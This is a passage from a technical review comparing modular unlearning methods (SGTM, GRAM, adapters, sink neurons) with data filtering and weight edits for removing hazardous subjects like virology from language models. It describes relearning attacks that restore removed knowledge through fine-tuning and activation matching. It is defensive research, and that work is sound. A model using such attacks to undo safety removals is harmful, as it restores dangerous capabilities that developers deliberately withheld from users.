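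Shilov and colleagues avoid both problems with Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). They compute every gradient normally, then set the gradients of the protected weights to zero just before the update. The earlier weight in the example gets the correct value of +2, and the protected units keep both their incoming and their outgoing weights. The difference was large in a test on Wikipedia, where the original form of gradient routing ended training with about the same losses as a model trained without biology articles had after only 20% of its training. *Selective modularity*, a research agenda by members of the original team, also recommends masking weights, because it lets the developer protect more layers with less harm to performance.

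### How SGTM treats labelled and unlabelled text

SGTM divides the training data into three groups and applies a different rule to each:

| Training data | Module in the forward pass | Module weights | Shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the subject | On | Updated | Not updated |
| Labelled as something else | Set to zero | Not updated | Updated |
| Unlabelled | On | Updated | Updated |

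Training on text from other subjects with the module at zero teaches the shared weights to manage without it. This guards against co-adaptation.

The two-weight example shows the rules applied together. Fact A is the subject to be removed, and fact B appears both with and without a label. Training from zero weights now has to meet three conditions: the shared weights must answer B correctly by themselves, and with the module added they must answer both A and B correctly. The shared weights end at (0.6, 0.8) and the module at (0.4, −0.3). Their sum is (1, 0.5), the result of ordinary joint training, and deleting the module leaves exactly the retrained reference. In the earlier version, the module had to be switched off whenever the model answered B. Here it can stay on, because it contributes $0.4 \times 0.6 - 0.3 \times 0.8 = 0$ to that answer.

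The middle row of the table carries a risk that *Selective modularity* warns developers about. If a virology passage is mislabelled as something else, the model has to predict it without the module, and everything it learns from the passage goes into the shared weights. Shilov and colleagues' method therefore applies that label only where the classifier is confident and leaves doubtful text unlabelled.

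In the main experiment, the researchers removed biology from a 254-million-parameter Wikipedia model like the ones Wybitul and colleagues trained. They put articles that Wikipedia's own classifier placed under biology in the first group, a random 10% of the other articles in the second, and the remaining 90% in the third. The module was also the same size as the one Wybitul and colleagues used, with one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units per block. It contained about 4.2 million weights, or 1.7% of the model.

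### What SGTM gained and cost on Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with two models trained on filtered data. One filter removed only the articles classified as biology, while a stricter one also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science, which were likely to contain more biology. After deleting the SGTM module, they fitted a correction to each token's score in every model, so that a model that had only become less likely to predict biology words wouldn't appear to have lost the knowledge. They then expressed each loss as a compute penalty, which is how much less compute an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same loss.

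| Test articles | SGTM | Filter for biology only | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry and earth science | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| Other subjects | 5% | −10% | −15% |

The filtered models did better than the ordinary one on other subjects because they used the same total compute on a narrower range of text. The paper reports SGTM's penalty on those subjects as 5% in its results and 6% in its introduction. The penalty is larger for a developer who would otherwise filter the data, since the gap between SGTM and the model filtered for biology is about 15 percentage points.

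In return, SGTM removed more biology. At any given level of general performance, its loss on biology was higher than either filtered model's, and it still learned much more medicine and chemistry than the strictly filtered model. A filter has to keep or discard a whole article, but SGTM could learn from an article on medicine while much of the biology in it apparently went to the removable module.

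But the model had learned little biology to begin with. Even with the module on, its penalty on biology was 85%, meaning it performed on biology only as well as an ordinary model after 15% of the training compute. Deleting the module reduced that 15% to 1%. A tiny module that has to learn a subject without help from the shared weights learns it badly, which accounts for part of SGTM's success at removal. Shilov and colleagues found that looser masks made the model more useful to the module's owner but made removal less complete.

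### Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM)

Roland and colleagues designed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which they published in July 2026, for several subjects at once. Next to the ordinary MLP in each transformer block, which they call the core, they place one smaller MLP for each subject. The layer computes

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

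where $E_1$ is the core, the other $E_i$ are the subject modules, and each $m_i$ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. Attention layers and token embeddings are shared by all subjects, whereas SGTM also reserves an attention head for the module.

In a model with 800 million parameters, the core had 6,400 hidden units per block. The modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp each had 640 hidden units per block, or about 49 million weights per module. Lisp stood in for a company's private code because it is rare compared with the languages in the general data.

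Two probabilities control how strictly training separates the subjects:

- On subject text, the core and the matching module are both on. The module always updates, and the core updates with probability $p_{\text{as}}$.
- On general text, the core is on and always updates. With probability $p_{\text{cr}}$, one randomly chosen module is on as well, and it updates too.

With $p_{\text{as}} = 0$, labelled subject text never changes the shared weights, as in SGTM. Roland and colleagues instead used 0.5 for the four realistic subjects, so half of the virology batches changed those weights. Their reason for accepting this depends on their measure of performance, the compute ratio, which is the share of an ordinary model's training run needed to reach the tested model's loss. A ratio of 0.6 means the tested model predicts a kind of text as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training.

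They varied $p_{\text{as}}$ in small models trained on children's stories, where the "subjects" were story topics such as alien encounters:

| Compute ratio on | $p_{\text{as}} = 0$ | $p_{\text{as}} = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| General stories | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| A topic with its module on | 0.88 | 1.04 |
| A topic with its module off | 0.69 | 0.89 |

Letting topic stories update the core improves the model's performance on everything, including the topics meant to be removed. Allowing a moderate amount of this updating improves general performance but reduces separation. There is also a limit to how low the ratio on a removed topic can go, because a story about aliens is mostly ordinary English. Models that had never seen a topic still had an average ratio of 0.78 on it.

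The other probability, $p_{\text{cr}}$, keeps general performance steady whichever modules are on. With $p_{\text{cr}} = 0$, the ratio on general stories was 0.98 with every module off but 0.87 with one on, because the modules had never trained on general text and interfered with performance on it. Between 0.4 and 0.8, the ratio was about 0.93 whether or not a module was on. At 1, the core never trained on general stories without modules, so co-adaptation again made it depend on them, and its ratio fell to 0.79 when they were removed. Roland and colleagues chose 0.5 for the stories and 0.2 for the realistic subjects.

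### Adding the subject after training

Another way to keep a subject separate is to leave it out of pretraining and add it later in a removable part. The developer trains a base model on filtered data, freezes it, and then trains a low-rank adapter (LoRA) for each subject. For a weight matrix $W$, the adapted layer computes

$$Wx + BAx,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are much smaller than $W$, because the product $Ax$ has only $r$ entries. Roland and colleagues used adapters with $r \approx 128$ on the two MLP matrices of each block, which gave each adapter as many weights as a GRAM module.

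Deleting an adapter leaves exactly the filtered base model, so labelled virology text cannot have influenced what remains. GRAM gives no such guarantee when $p_{\text{as}}$ is above zero. With accurate labels, though, the methods gave similar results on the children's stories:

| Compute ratio on | GRAM | LoRA on a filtered base | Separate filtered models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General stories | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
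| A topic the model should keep | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| A topic the model should lack | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

LoRA scored low on general stories because every single-run method had the same compute budget, so the base model had to stop training early to leave compute for the adapters. A weaker base also predicts the missing topics worse, which probably accounts for some of LoRA's apparent advantage in the last row. On the realistic subjects, which made up only 1% of the data, GRAM and LoRA performed about equally. Roland and colleagues caution that so little subject data favours LoRA, because small adapters may lack the capacity to learn a subject from a much larger body of text.

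In models with 100 million parameters, LoRA adapters trained by GRAM's rules behaved like GRAM modules, and small MLPs added to a frozen base behaved like LoRA adapters. The training procedure therefore matters more than the form of the removable part, though GRAM's modules did combine better when several were on at once.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) combines gradient routing with two adapters in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own outputs. When a detector flags an output as unintended behaviour, the method updates only the "forget" adapter. It doubles that adapter's gradient because blocking the other adapter would otherwise halve the total update.

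### Absorption

When a developer routes some of the text on a subject to a module, what the model learns from the rest appears to end up there too, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. This is their reason for routing labelled virology text, for example, instead of simply deleting it. They hypothesize that training on labelled text creates features in the module that are useful for the wider subject. Those features would then help the model predict related text that nobody labelled. Because the model would make smaller errors on that text, training would do less to build the same features in the shared weights.

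In a simple example, a model has one shared weight $s$ and one module weight $m$. Its answer on the subject is $s + m$, and the right answer is 1. Labelled examples update only $m$, while unlabelled examples update both weights equally. If half the examples have labels, $m$ moves twice as far as $s$, and training stops at $m = 2/3$ and $s = 1/3$. Deleting the module leaves an answer of 1/3. If the developer instead uses the labels to filter out the labelled examples and trains without a module, the unlabelled half trains $s$ alone, and $s$ reaches 1.

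The order of the examples matters too. If the labelled ones come first, $m$ reaches 1 before any unlabelled example arrives, so the error is already zero and $s$ never changes. In a deeper network, absorption might also strengthen itself. The gradient for a hidden unit's incoming weights is proportional to its outgoing weights, and vice versa, so a unit that already contributes to an answer can learn faster than one that doesn't.

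This explanation requires the module to be on when the model reads unlabelled text. According to *Selective modularity*, other modular methods fail when labels are missing because they don't meet this condition. In DEMix, unlabelled virology text would pass only through the general-text expert, which would have to learn it. With LoRA, the base model reads the unlabelled text before the virology adapter exists.

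### Evidence from narrow labels and gradients

Some of the evidence comes from experiments that labelled only a small part of a subject. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million parameters and chose a single dimension of the residual stream. At every position where the next token was "California", they blocked the gradient to all the other dimensions in layers 6 to 18. They then looked for the tokens whose output weights were most closely aligned with the chosen dimension. "California" came first, as expected, but the top ten also included Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida and Sacramento, which they had not routed. In the virology experiment, the loss on biology papers remained 0.17 above its original value even when the researchers excluded the 20 routed tokens from the calculation.

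These results show that a module can collect more than the developer labelled, but not that the shared weights learned less as a result, which is the third step of the hypothesis.

Shilov and colleagues measured the updates more directly. They trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish. Spanish was the subject to be removed, and every Spanish story was labelled. After training, they fed the model test stories as unlabelled data and measured the relative size of the update each story would cause, $\lVert\nabla_\theta\rVert/\lVert\theta\rVert$, separately for the module and the shared weights. Dividing by the size of the weights makes the two groups comparable.

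Spanish stories produced larger relative updates in the module than in the shared weights, and English stories did the reverse. The module also responded far more to Spanish than to English. Shilov and colleagues take this as confirmation that absorption occurs. But in the shared weights, Spanish and English stories produced updates of similar size, with English only slightly ahead, so by this measure unlabelled Spanish would still change the shared weights considerably. The researchers suggest that the direction of the updates also matters, and leave that for future work.

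The measurement is also limited because it was made on a finished model whose module had specialised with perfect labels. When labels are missing, the module has to specialise while unlabelled text is already training the shared weights, and the measurement does not cover that period.

### Training with missing labels

Researchers have tested whether modules beat filtering when the labels are incomplete, using all three versions of gradient routing.

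Cloud and colleagues used children's stories that mention forests or trees as the forget set, and treated some of them as unlabelled. Whenever any labels were missing, their method raised the loss on forest stories more than filtering did. It also made the model worse at other stories, in proportion to the amount of text they routed. With DEMix, unless every forest story had a label, deleting the forest expert improved predictions on forest stories, the opposite of the aim, because the general expert had trained on far more text, including the unlabelled forest stories.

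In the English and Spanish experiment, Shilov and colleagues left varying shares of the Spanish stories unlabelled. Filtering quickly became less effective as that share grew, because the model learned a good deal of Spanish from even a small amount in the training data. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, SGTM's final loss on Spanish was almost as high as if the model had seen none, and by their own measure little leaked into the shared weights even when much more was unlabelled. On English, SGTM ended up only about as good as the filtered model was 80% of the way through training.

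Another experiment simulated classifiers that make both kinds of mistake, missing some Spanish and flagging some English. SGTM removed Spanish better than filtering at most combinations of error rates, most clearly when the classifier found between 40% and 80% of the Spanish. Filtering could match it only when the classifier missed nothing. But SGTM did worse on English in most cases, and by the most when the classifier was accurate. A developer with excellent labels therefore has little reason to choose SGTM over filtering if the only aim is one model without the subject.

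Roland and colleagues ran the most realistic of these tests. They removed half the labels from the data for a model with 400 million parameters. On unlabelled text, GRAM switched on and updated the core and all four modules. Filtering and LoRA treated unlabelled text as general text. After the researchers removed all four subjects, the compute ratios were:

| Method, with half the labels | General text | Removed subjects |
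|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| LoRA on a filtered base | not stated | 0.85 |

The difference on the removed subjects is far larger than the error margins of about 0.01, and achieving it lowered GRAM's score on general text by only three points.

GRAM needed a different design to achieve this. The researchers shrank the core to 95% of an ordinary MLP and each module to 1.25%, so that together they were the size of one ordinary MLP. They also trained GRAM on labelled subject text at three or four times its frequency in the data, compared with one or two times for LoRA. That gave GRAM's modules extra chances to specialise, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how each method treats unlabelled text.

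### How well established is the mechanism?

The tests with missing labels show clearly that gradient routing removes more than filtering does. They support absorption less directly, because they measure the loss after deletion and not where training stored each piece of knowledge. For example, the shared weights might have learned some virology in a form that works only with the module. Deleting the module would then raise the loss on virology without removing everything the model learned about it.

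Roland and colleagues say in a summary of their work that each module learned far less from unlabelled text on other subjects than those subjects' own modules did. Their evidence is the large drop in performance after deletion. But in the test with half the labels they always deleted all four modules together, so the drop shows only that the knowledge was somewhere in the modules. Knowledge of virology could have been spread over all four. Their paper lists the absorption account among its open questions. *Selective modularity* describes the dynamics as poorly understood, and the questions it leaves open include whether absorbing features reinforce themselves and whether the same features end up together in every training run.

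It is also unclear how well absorption works when labels are missing because of the mistakes real classifiers make. In the controlled tests, the missing labels were a random sample, so the labelled text resembled the unlabelled text. A classifier for hazardous biology is more likely to miss a particular kind of document, such as a veterinary report that describes a dangerous virus in unfamiliar terms. The module would have trained on nothing similar, and its features might be of little use for predicting the report. Roland and colleagues name errors of this kind as a subject for further research. The Wikipedia experiment comes closest to testing them, because the biology in articles on medicine and chemistry differs from the biology in articles labelled as biology. SGTM removed more biology than filtering in that experiment, but the model had learned little biology to begin with.

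## Does modular removal resist recovery better than weight edits?

Deleting a module raises a model's loss on the subject the module held, but so does a weight edit that only suppresses the knowledge. Three studies of removable modules have therefore compared both kinds of removal using the same relearning test. Each study also included a reference model trained without the unwanted data.

### What filtering achieves

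In *Deep Ignorance*, O’Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of how long filtering keeps a language model from recovering the removed knowledge. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to dangerous biology. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, about 8% of the pretraining documents. Their weak filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but for the last 50 billion it used a small classifier to keep flagged documents that looked harmless. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

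For comparison, they edited the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's activations when it processes the unwanted subject. They also tried a version with latent adversarial training, which disturbs the activations during the edit to make the safeguard harder to undo.

Before any tampering, filtering and circuit breaking looked about equally good. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, and filtering on cloze questions, where the model completes an answer without seeing the options. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as the edited ones, and filtering had caused no visible loss of general ability.

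Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text gave a clearer result. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' biology scores did not change. Wikipedia text teaches a model very little about dangerous biology, so most of the knowledge that came back in the edited models must have been there already.

O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 300 million tokens large in absolute terms, since anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be the bigger obstacle, and note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt, and the filtered models answered well when given a paper containing the answer.

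How much better filtering resists recovery than weight edits depends on how the developer filters. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared RMU with three kinds of filtering in models with 1.8 billion parameters. To regain the unfiltered model's performance, a model trained without the flagged documents needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model. The factor was 3 when the developer kept the unwanted tokens in the text but didn't train the model to predict them, and 13 when the developer removed those tokens altogether. The meaning of "as good as filtering" therefore depends on which filter was used in the comparison. The gap between RMU and filtering also widened as the models grew.

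### SGTM against RMU

Shilov and colleagues compared the methods on 254-million-parameter models trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. They deleted the biology module from one model (SGTM), edited an ordinary model with RMU, and trained two others on filtered data. They then fine-tuned all the weights of each model on equal parts biology and other text until its loss on biology was as low as the ordinary model's before editing.

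| Model | Steps to regain the ordinary model's loss | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filter for biology only | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7-billion-token corpus, or about 137 million tokens. To recover, the SGTM model had to be trained on two thirds of that amount, which is close to relearning the subject from scratch. The RMU model needed about a tenth of that total. The filtered models, which lacked the knowledge, acquired it slowly, so RMU's speed is good evidence that most of the biology was still in its weights. The difference between 325 and 350 steps means little, because all the counts are multiples of 25 and it may be a single measurement interval.

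SGTM might also have resisted recovery because it was damaged and learned slowly, since its loss on general text was higher than either filtered model's. To test this, Shilov and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning using earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, from steps 8,000 and 8,500 of a run of about 9,700, when their general loss was about the same as SGTM's or slightly higher. SGTM still took about as many steps as the model filtered for biology only, and its biology loss stayed higher than the strictly filtered model's for about the first 100 steps.

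General damage therefore isn't the main reason for SGTM's resistance. SGTM did show a small weakness in the same check. Its biology loss at first fell faster than that of the model filtered only for biology, before the two curves merged. Shilov and colleagues suggest that deleting the module removed some of the biology knowledge only superficially.

The sevenfold difference may not apply to every version of SGTM. The relearning test used the strictest version, which had learned little biology even before deletion. Its compute penalty at that stage was 85%, compared with 30% for a looser version. After deletion, the looser version's penalty was 88%, compared with 95% for the model filtered for biology only. The looser version might well relearn faster.

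The RMU edit was also light. The paper lists a single setting, 250 steps on batches of four passages, or about 1,000 passages in total. The fine-tuning used about as much biology text in its first four steps.

### GRAM and LoRA against MaxEnt

Roland and colleagues measured recovery with the compute ratio. Raw losses are hard to compare, because the same drop in loss takes far more computation late in training than early on. They recorded the ordinary model's loss on each kind of text about 100 times during training and fitted a curve to it:

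$$L(s) = A\,(s + s_0)^{-\alpha}.$$

Here $s$ is the number of training steps, and the fit determines $A$, $s_0$ and $\alpha$. Reading the curve backwards gives $L^{-1}(\ell)$, the step at which the ordinary model had a loss of $\ell$. The compute ratio of a tested model is then

$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{tested}})}{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{ordinary}})},$$

where $\ell_{\text{ordinary}}$ is the ordinary model's final loss. The ratio is very sensitive to small differences in loss. If $\alpha = 0.1$ and $s_0$ is negligible, a loss 5% above the ordinary model's gives a ratio of $1.05^{-10}$, or 0.61.

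To test recovery in models with 800 million parameters, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 512 passages from each removed subject. The passages for a subject contain about 0.5 million tokens, or 1.3% of the 40 million tokens on that subject that the ordinary model was trained on. The researchers allowed up to 200 passes over these passages and kept the lowest loss the model reached on other text about the subject.

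GRAM and LoRA adapters on a filtered base model performed close to filtering, both before and after this fine-tuning. MaxEnt, the weight edit that trains a model to be maximally uncertain on forget text, also lowered the ratio on the removed subjects, but fine-tuning reversed most of the drop. Roland and colleagues trained three models per method, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain these results.

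They give exact figures for the smaller models trained on children's stories, where the fine-tuning used 128 passages on each removed topic:

| Method | Removed topics before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.780 | 0.870 | 0.090 |
| GRAM | 0.766 | 0.855 | 0.089 |
| LoRA on a filtered base | 0.692 | 0.774 | 0.082 |
| Separate fully fine-tuned copies | 0.722 | 0.806 | 0.084 |
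| MaxEnt | 0.840 | 0.983 | 0.143 |

The filtered models had never seen the topics, so their gain of 0.09 is new learning. GRAM also gained 0.09. MaxEnt gained 0.14 and ended almost level with the ordinary model.

These figures are weaker evidence against MaxEnt than its final score suggests. MaxEnt ended 0.113 above filtering, but it started 0.060 above, so about half of the gap exists because it had forgotten less to begin with. The error margins on its two scores are also 0.05 to 0.06. The test with 800 million parameters is more convincing because MaxEnt's ratio in that test was low before the fine-tuning.

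DEMix had by far the lowest score after fine-tuning, at 0.30. But its ratio on general stories was only 0.25, so it was bad at prediction in general.

### Does the result hold in larger models?

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison of GRAM, LoRA and filtering at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger models trained on proportionally more text, and each subject's share of the data stayed the same. All the tested models kept virology and lost the other three subjects. As size increased, the filtered models' compute ratio on the removed subjects fell, before and after fine-tuning, and the ratios for GRAM and LoRA followed closely. The experiment didn't include MaxEnt, so it doesn't show whether the gap between modules and weight edits grows with model size.

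Part of the improvement after fine-tuning comes from the design of the test. The fine-tuning always used about 0.5 million tokens per subject, which was about 22% of what the ordinary model had read on each subject at the smallest size but only 0.2% at the largest. The attack therefore became about a hundred times weaker relative to the knowledge it was meant to restore. A fixed budget makes sense for an attacker who can find only a limited amount of text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* instead measured the amount needed for full recovery, and found that larger models need less as a share of their pretraining. The two results are compatible if the amount needed grows with model size, but more slowly than pretraining does.

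The two largest sizes also had only one training run each, and the 5-billion-parameter GRAM model's compute ratio on virology, which it was supposed to keep, was well above the trend. Roland and colleagues trace this to a change in how they combined gradients. Each training step adds up the gradients of several small batches. In the smaller GRAM models, all the small batches in a step had to update the same parts of the network, which weakened the modules' training. They compensated by showing those models subject text three or four times as often. At 5 billion parameters, they fixed the weak training by letting each small batch update its own parts, but they kept the extra subject text.

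A single pair of runs at 200 million parameters supports this explanation. The new procedure raised GRAM's ratio on the retained subject from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the ratio on removed subjects almost unchanged, at 0.70 and 0.69. The odd result is therefore probably weak evidence about removal. However, the largest GRAM model differs from the smaller ones in training procedure as well as size.

### NULLs against NPO

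The third comparison concerns a single source, the seven Harry Potter books. Ghosal and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model on 3.8 billion tokens from the books and general web text. They sorted the web text into 5,000 clusters by meaning, gave each cluster its own set of sink neurons, and treated the books as one more cluster. The reference was a model of the same size trained only on the web text.

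With the books' sinks off, the model's loss on the books matched the reference model's. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on one part of the books and measured the loss on another part. The two models learned at almost the same rate. But in an ordinary transformer that had unlearned the books with NPO, the loss on the other part fell sharply, and ten steps of fine-tuning undid the unlearning.

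They also searched for prompts that would make the model reproduce passages from the books. Their score divides the length of a passage by the length of the shortest prompt that produces it, so memorised text gets a high score. With the sinks off, the scores were close to the reference's. Neither test covers an attacker who can switch the sinks back on.

This is the best control of the three studies because the reference lacks only the source in question. But the test covers just one set of books, and as in the Wikipedia test, Ghosal and colleagues describe no retain loss for NPO, which may make NPO a weaker baseline than it could be.

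### What each method costs

Modules are much cheaper than filtering when a developer wants several versions of a model. In the main experiment by Roland and colleagues, there were five versions, one with no special subjects and four with one each:

| Method | Training compute, relative to one ordinary model | Weights to store for all five versions |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 5 | about 4 billion |
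| Separate fully fine-tuned copies | 1 | about 4 billion |
| MaxEnt | 1 | about 4 billion |
| LoRA on a filtered base | 1 | about 1 billion |
| GRAM | 1 | about 1 billion |

GRAM's four modules add about 197 million weights to a model with 800 million. With one module on, the model uses at most 10% more weights in its MLP layers than an ordinary model. Four modules allow 16 combinations of subjects, and filtering would need a separate training run for each, so the saving in training could be even larger.

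A developer who wants only one model, without virology, needs just one filtered training run. The filter adds very little to the cost, and there are no modules to build. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that using GRAM in a commercial training run would take significant engineering work. If the model already exists, editing its weights costs less than either filtering or GRAM.

Modules have no advantage over weight edits in general performance, so the case for them depends on how well they resist recovery. On the children's stories, MaxEnt's compute ratio on general text was 0.96, the same as filtering's, while GRAM scored 0.94 and LoRA 0.84. SGTM had a compute penalty of about 5% on Wikipedia, and NULLs showed no measurable drop in general performance.

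### Stronger weight edits

Each of the three relearning tests included only one weight edit, and none used the strongest one available. RMU was a reasonable choice for Shilov and colleagues, since a 2024 comparison had found that it offered the best or nearly the best trade-off between effectiveness and robustness. But the same year, Deeb and Roger showed that retraining restores most of the knowledge RMU hides. The MaxEnt and NPO objectives depend only on the model's outputs, so a model can meet them by suppressing knowledge without removing it.

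Some newer weight edits resist recovery better. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, accuracy after MLP Breaking combined with CIR and MCU stayed near chance when the model was retrained on separate facts. The paper also tries a harsher attack, which trains the edited model to reproduce the original model's MLP activations on part of the forgotten material. This is a stress test, since anyone who had the original model would have no need to attack the edited one. The attack returned accuracy on the remaining facts almost to its original level in the model edited with gradient ascent, and raised it noticeably in the one edited with MLP Breaking and CIR. Adding MCU to the latter edit made the rise several times smaller on both datasets.

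*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), however, reports that neither its own edit, K-FADE, nor any earlier method it compared withstood fine-tuning. Nearly all the performance on hazardous biology returned after 200 steps with batches of eight. K-FADE was most resistant to fine-tuning on Wikipedia text but remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on related documents. The paper suggests that a company that fine-tunes its own model for customers could apply the edit again afterwards. This takes little compute, but it doesn't help once the weights are public.

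Distillation into a network with random starting weights is probably the strongest alternative to modular removal. In the experiments by Lee, Foote and colleagues, such a network relearned the removed knowledge about as slowly as the retrained reference. If it resisted relearning as well as GRAM or SGTM, the only remaining advantage of modules would be that they take less compute.

### Different information, different attacks

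The modular methods also used information that the weight edits lacked. SGTM used labels on biology articles throughout training, whereas RMU was applied to a model that had already mixed biology with everything else. The comparison is fair for a developer planning a new model, who can plan ahead. It doesn't cover later requests to remove a subject or source that nobody had set apart.

The recovery tests differ so much that their results can't be combined into one estimate:

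| Study | Text used for recovery | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| O’Brien and colleagues | Up to about 300 million tokens | Correct answers to biology questions |
| Shilov and colleagues | Up to 92 million tokens of biology | Steps until the loss returned to normal |
| Roland and colleagues, 800 million parameters | 0.5 million tokens per subject, repeated | Lowest loss reached |
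| Ghosal and colleagues | Part of the Harry Potter books | Loss on another part |

The attack on GRAM was by far the smallest of the first three, using less than a hundredth of the text needed for full recovery with SGTM. It was enough to reveal MaxEnt's weakness, but it doesn't show whether GRAM would still match filtering after 90 million tokens. Roland and colleagues describe their budget as that of a limited attacker.

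All three module studies also used loss to measure what the models knew. Shilov and colleagues say their models were too small to give meaningful results on tests of dangerous knowledge such as WMDP. They did check that the higher loss was spread across many biology tokens, not just a few extreme ones. But loss measures how well a model predicts papers, including their terminology and style. A model could regain the vocabulary of virology without being able to answer a practical question, or learn to answer a few important questions with hardly any change in its average loss.

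Multiple-choice tests may also overstate what a model knows. In *Deep Ignorance*, disturbing a filtered model's activations raised its multiple-choice score but not its score on cloze questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the model had learned general tricks for multiple-choice tests.

### What a fair contest would include

A fair comparison would use one architecture and one dataset. Researchers would train an ordinary model, a filtered one and one with a module, then apply several strong edits to the ordinary model, including MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU, and distillation. They would tune each method with equal effort. Before any attack, the models would need similar scores on both the forgotten subject and general text. Otherwise, a difference in starting scores could be mistaken for resistance, as partly happened with MaxEnt on the children's stories.

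The attacks should range from half a million to several hundred million tokens, with the learning rate chosen to suit the attacker. They should also include training on unrelated text, training on separate facts, and rounding the weights. The models would have to be large enough to answer questions about the subject, and each should be trained several times. Some versions should be trained on incompletely labeled data, because modules are supposed to beat filtering there.

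Part of this comparison is already possible without new pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues have published their filtered and unfiltered models, so other researchers can edit the unfiltered model and compare it with a filtered one, a reference that studies of Llama 3 lacked. There is still no module-trained model of the same size, and producing one would take another training run on 550 billion tokens.

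## What survives when a module is removed?

Setting a module's weights to zero erases everything stored in them. Any ability the model still has in the subject must come from elsewhere, such as shared weights that training failed to keep from learning the subject, retained knowledge that lets the model infer the missing part, or text that a user supplies.

### Leakage into the shared weights

Leakage is knowledge meant for a module that ends up in the shared weights. Shilov and colleagues measured it in their experiment with English and Spanish stories, where Spanish was the subject to remove. They first trained ordinary models on all the English text plus varying amounts of Spanish. This gave them a curve, $g$, from the number of Spanish tokens in the training data to the loss on Spanish. They then trained an SGTM model with some of the Spanish unlabelled, deleted the module and measured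 the remaining model's loss on Spanish, $\ell$. Their measure is

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{g^{-1}(\ell)}{n_u},$$

where $g^{-1}(\ell)$ is the number of Spanish tokens that would bring an ordinary model to the same loss, and $n_u$ is the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM model's training data.

In one run, 20% of the Spanish tokens, or 144 million, were unlabelled. After the module was removed, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was 965,000 divided by 144 million, or about 0.007. Data filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because every token the filter misses trains the model in the ordinary way.

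In the largest model, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when at most 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. Smaller models, down to 8 million parameters, leaked more at every share of unlabelled text. Leakage fell as models grew even though the module kept the same number of attention heads and hidden units, and so made up a smaller part of the larger models. This is encouraging, but even the largest of these models is tiny by commercial standards.

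The measure could overstate or understate leakage from unlabelled text. Labelled Spanish also updated the token embeddings, which remain after the deletion, so some of the apparent leakage may have come from labelled text. But Shilov and colleagues left out the correction to token scores that they used in their other tests, so a model that had only become less likely to produce Spanish words would seem to have leaked less than it did.

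GRAM lets subject text change the shared weights by design. In the 800-million-parameter model that Roland and colleagues trained, about 60 million tokens of virology, counting repeats, updated the core. That is more virology than the ordinary model read in total. But after the module was deleted, the model predicted virology about as badly as a filtered model did. The module was on during those updates, so it may have already learned most of the subject and left the core little to learn, or the core may have learned virology in a form that needs the module. GRAM's slow recovery under fine-tuning favours the first explanation, though that test was small. Nobody has published a leakage figure for GRAM that can be compared with SGTM's.

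In NULLs, leakage rose slightly as the articles' masks overlapped more, but the gap from the retrained model stayed small at every degree of overlap that Ghosal and colleagues tested.

Leakage is much larger when the developer adds the module to a finished model. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, do this for mixture-of-experts models with a method called REX. They add eight new experts to each layer, copied from the experts that the model uses most for text on the dangerous subject relative to general text. During further training, dangerous text updates only the new experts and the router, which assigns tokens to experts. The model processes general text without the new experts and updates the old ones. They hope the old experts will gradually lose the dangerous knowledge.

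In Intern-S2, deleting the new experts lowered accuracy on hazardous biology from 79.4% to 64.3%. Deleting equally many randomly chosen old experts left it at 78.9%, so the new experts mattered for biology in particular. But guessing gives 25%, so about 72% of the above-chance score survived the deletion. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the old experts and to parts such as the attention layers, which REX never updates. They therefore follow the deletion with a light RMU edit, which lowered accuracy further to 29.6%, a larger drop than the deletion caused.

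When unlearning is done by editing weights, all the knowledge starts out in the shared weights rather than leaking into them from a module. Whatever the edit fails to erase stays in those weights.

### Knowledge that the remaining data imply

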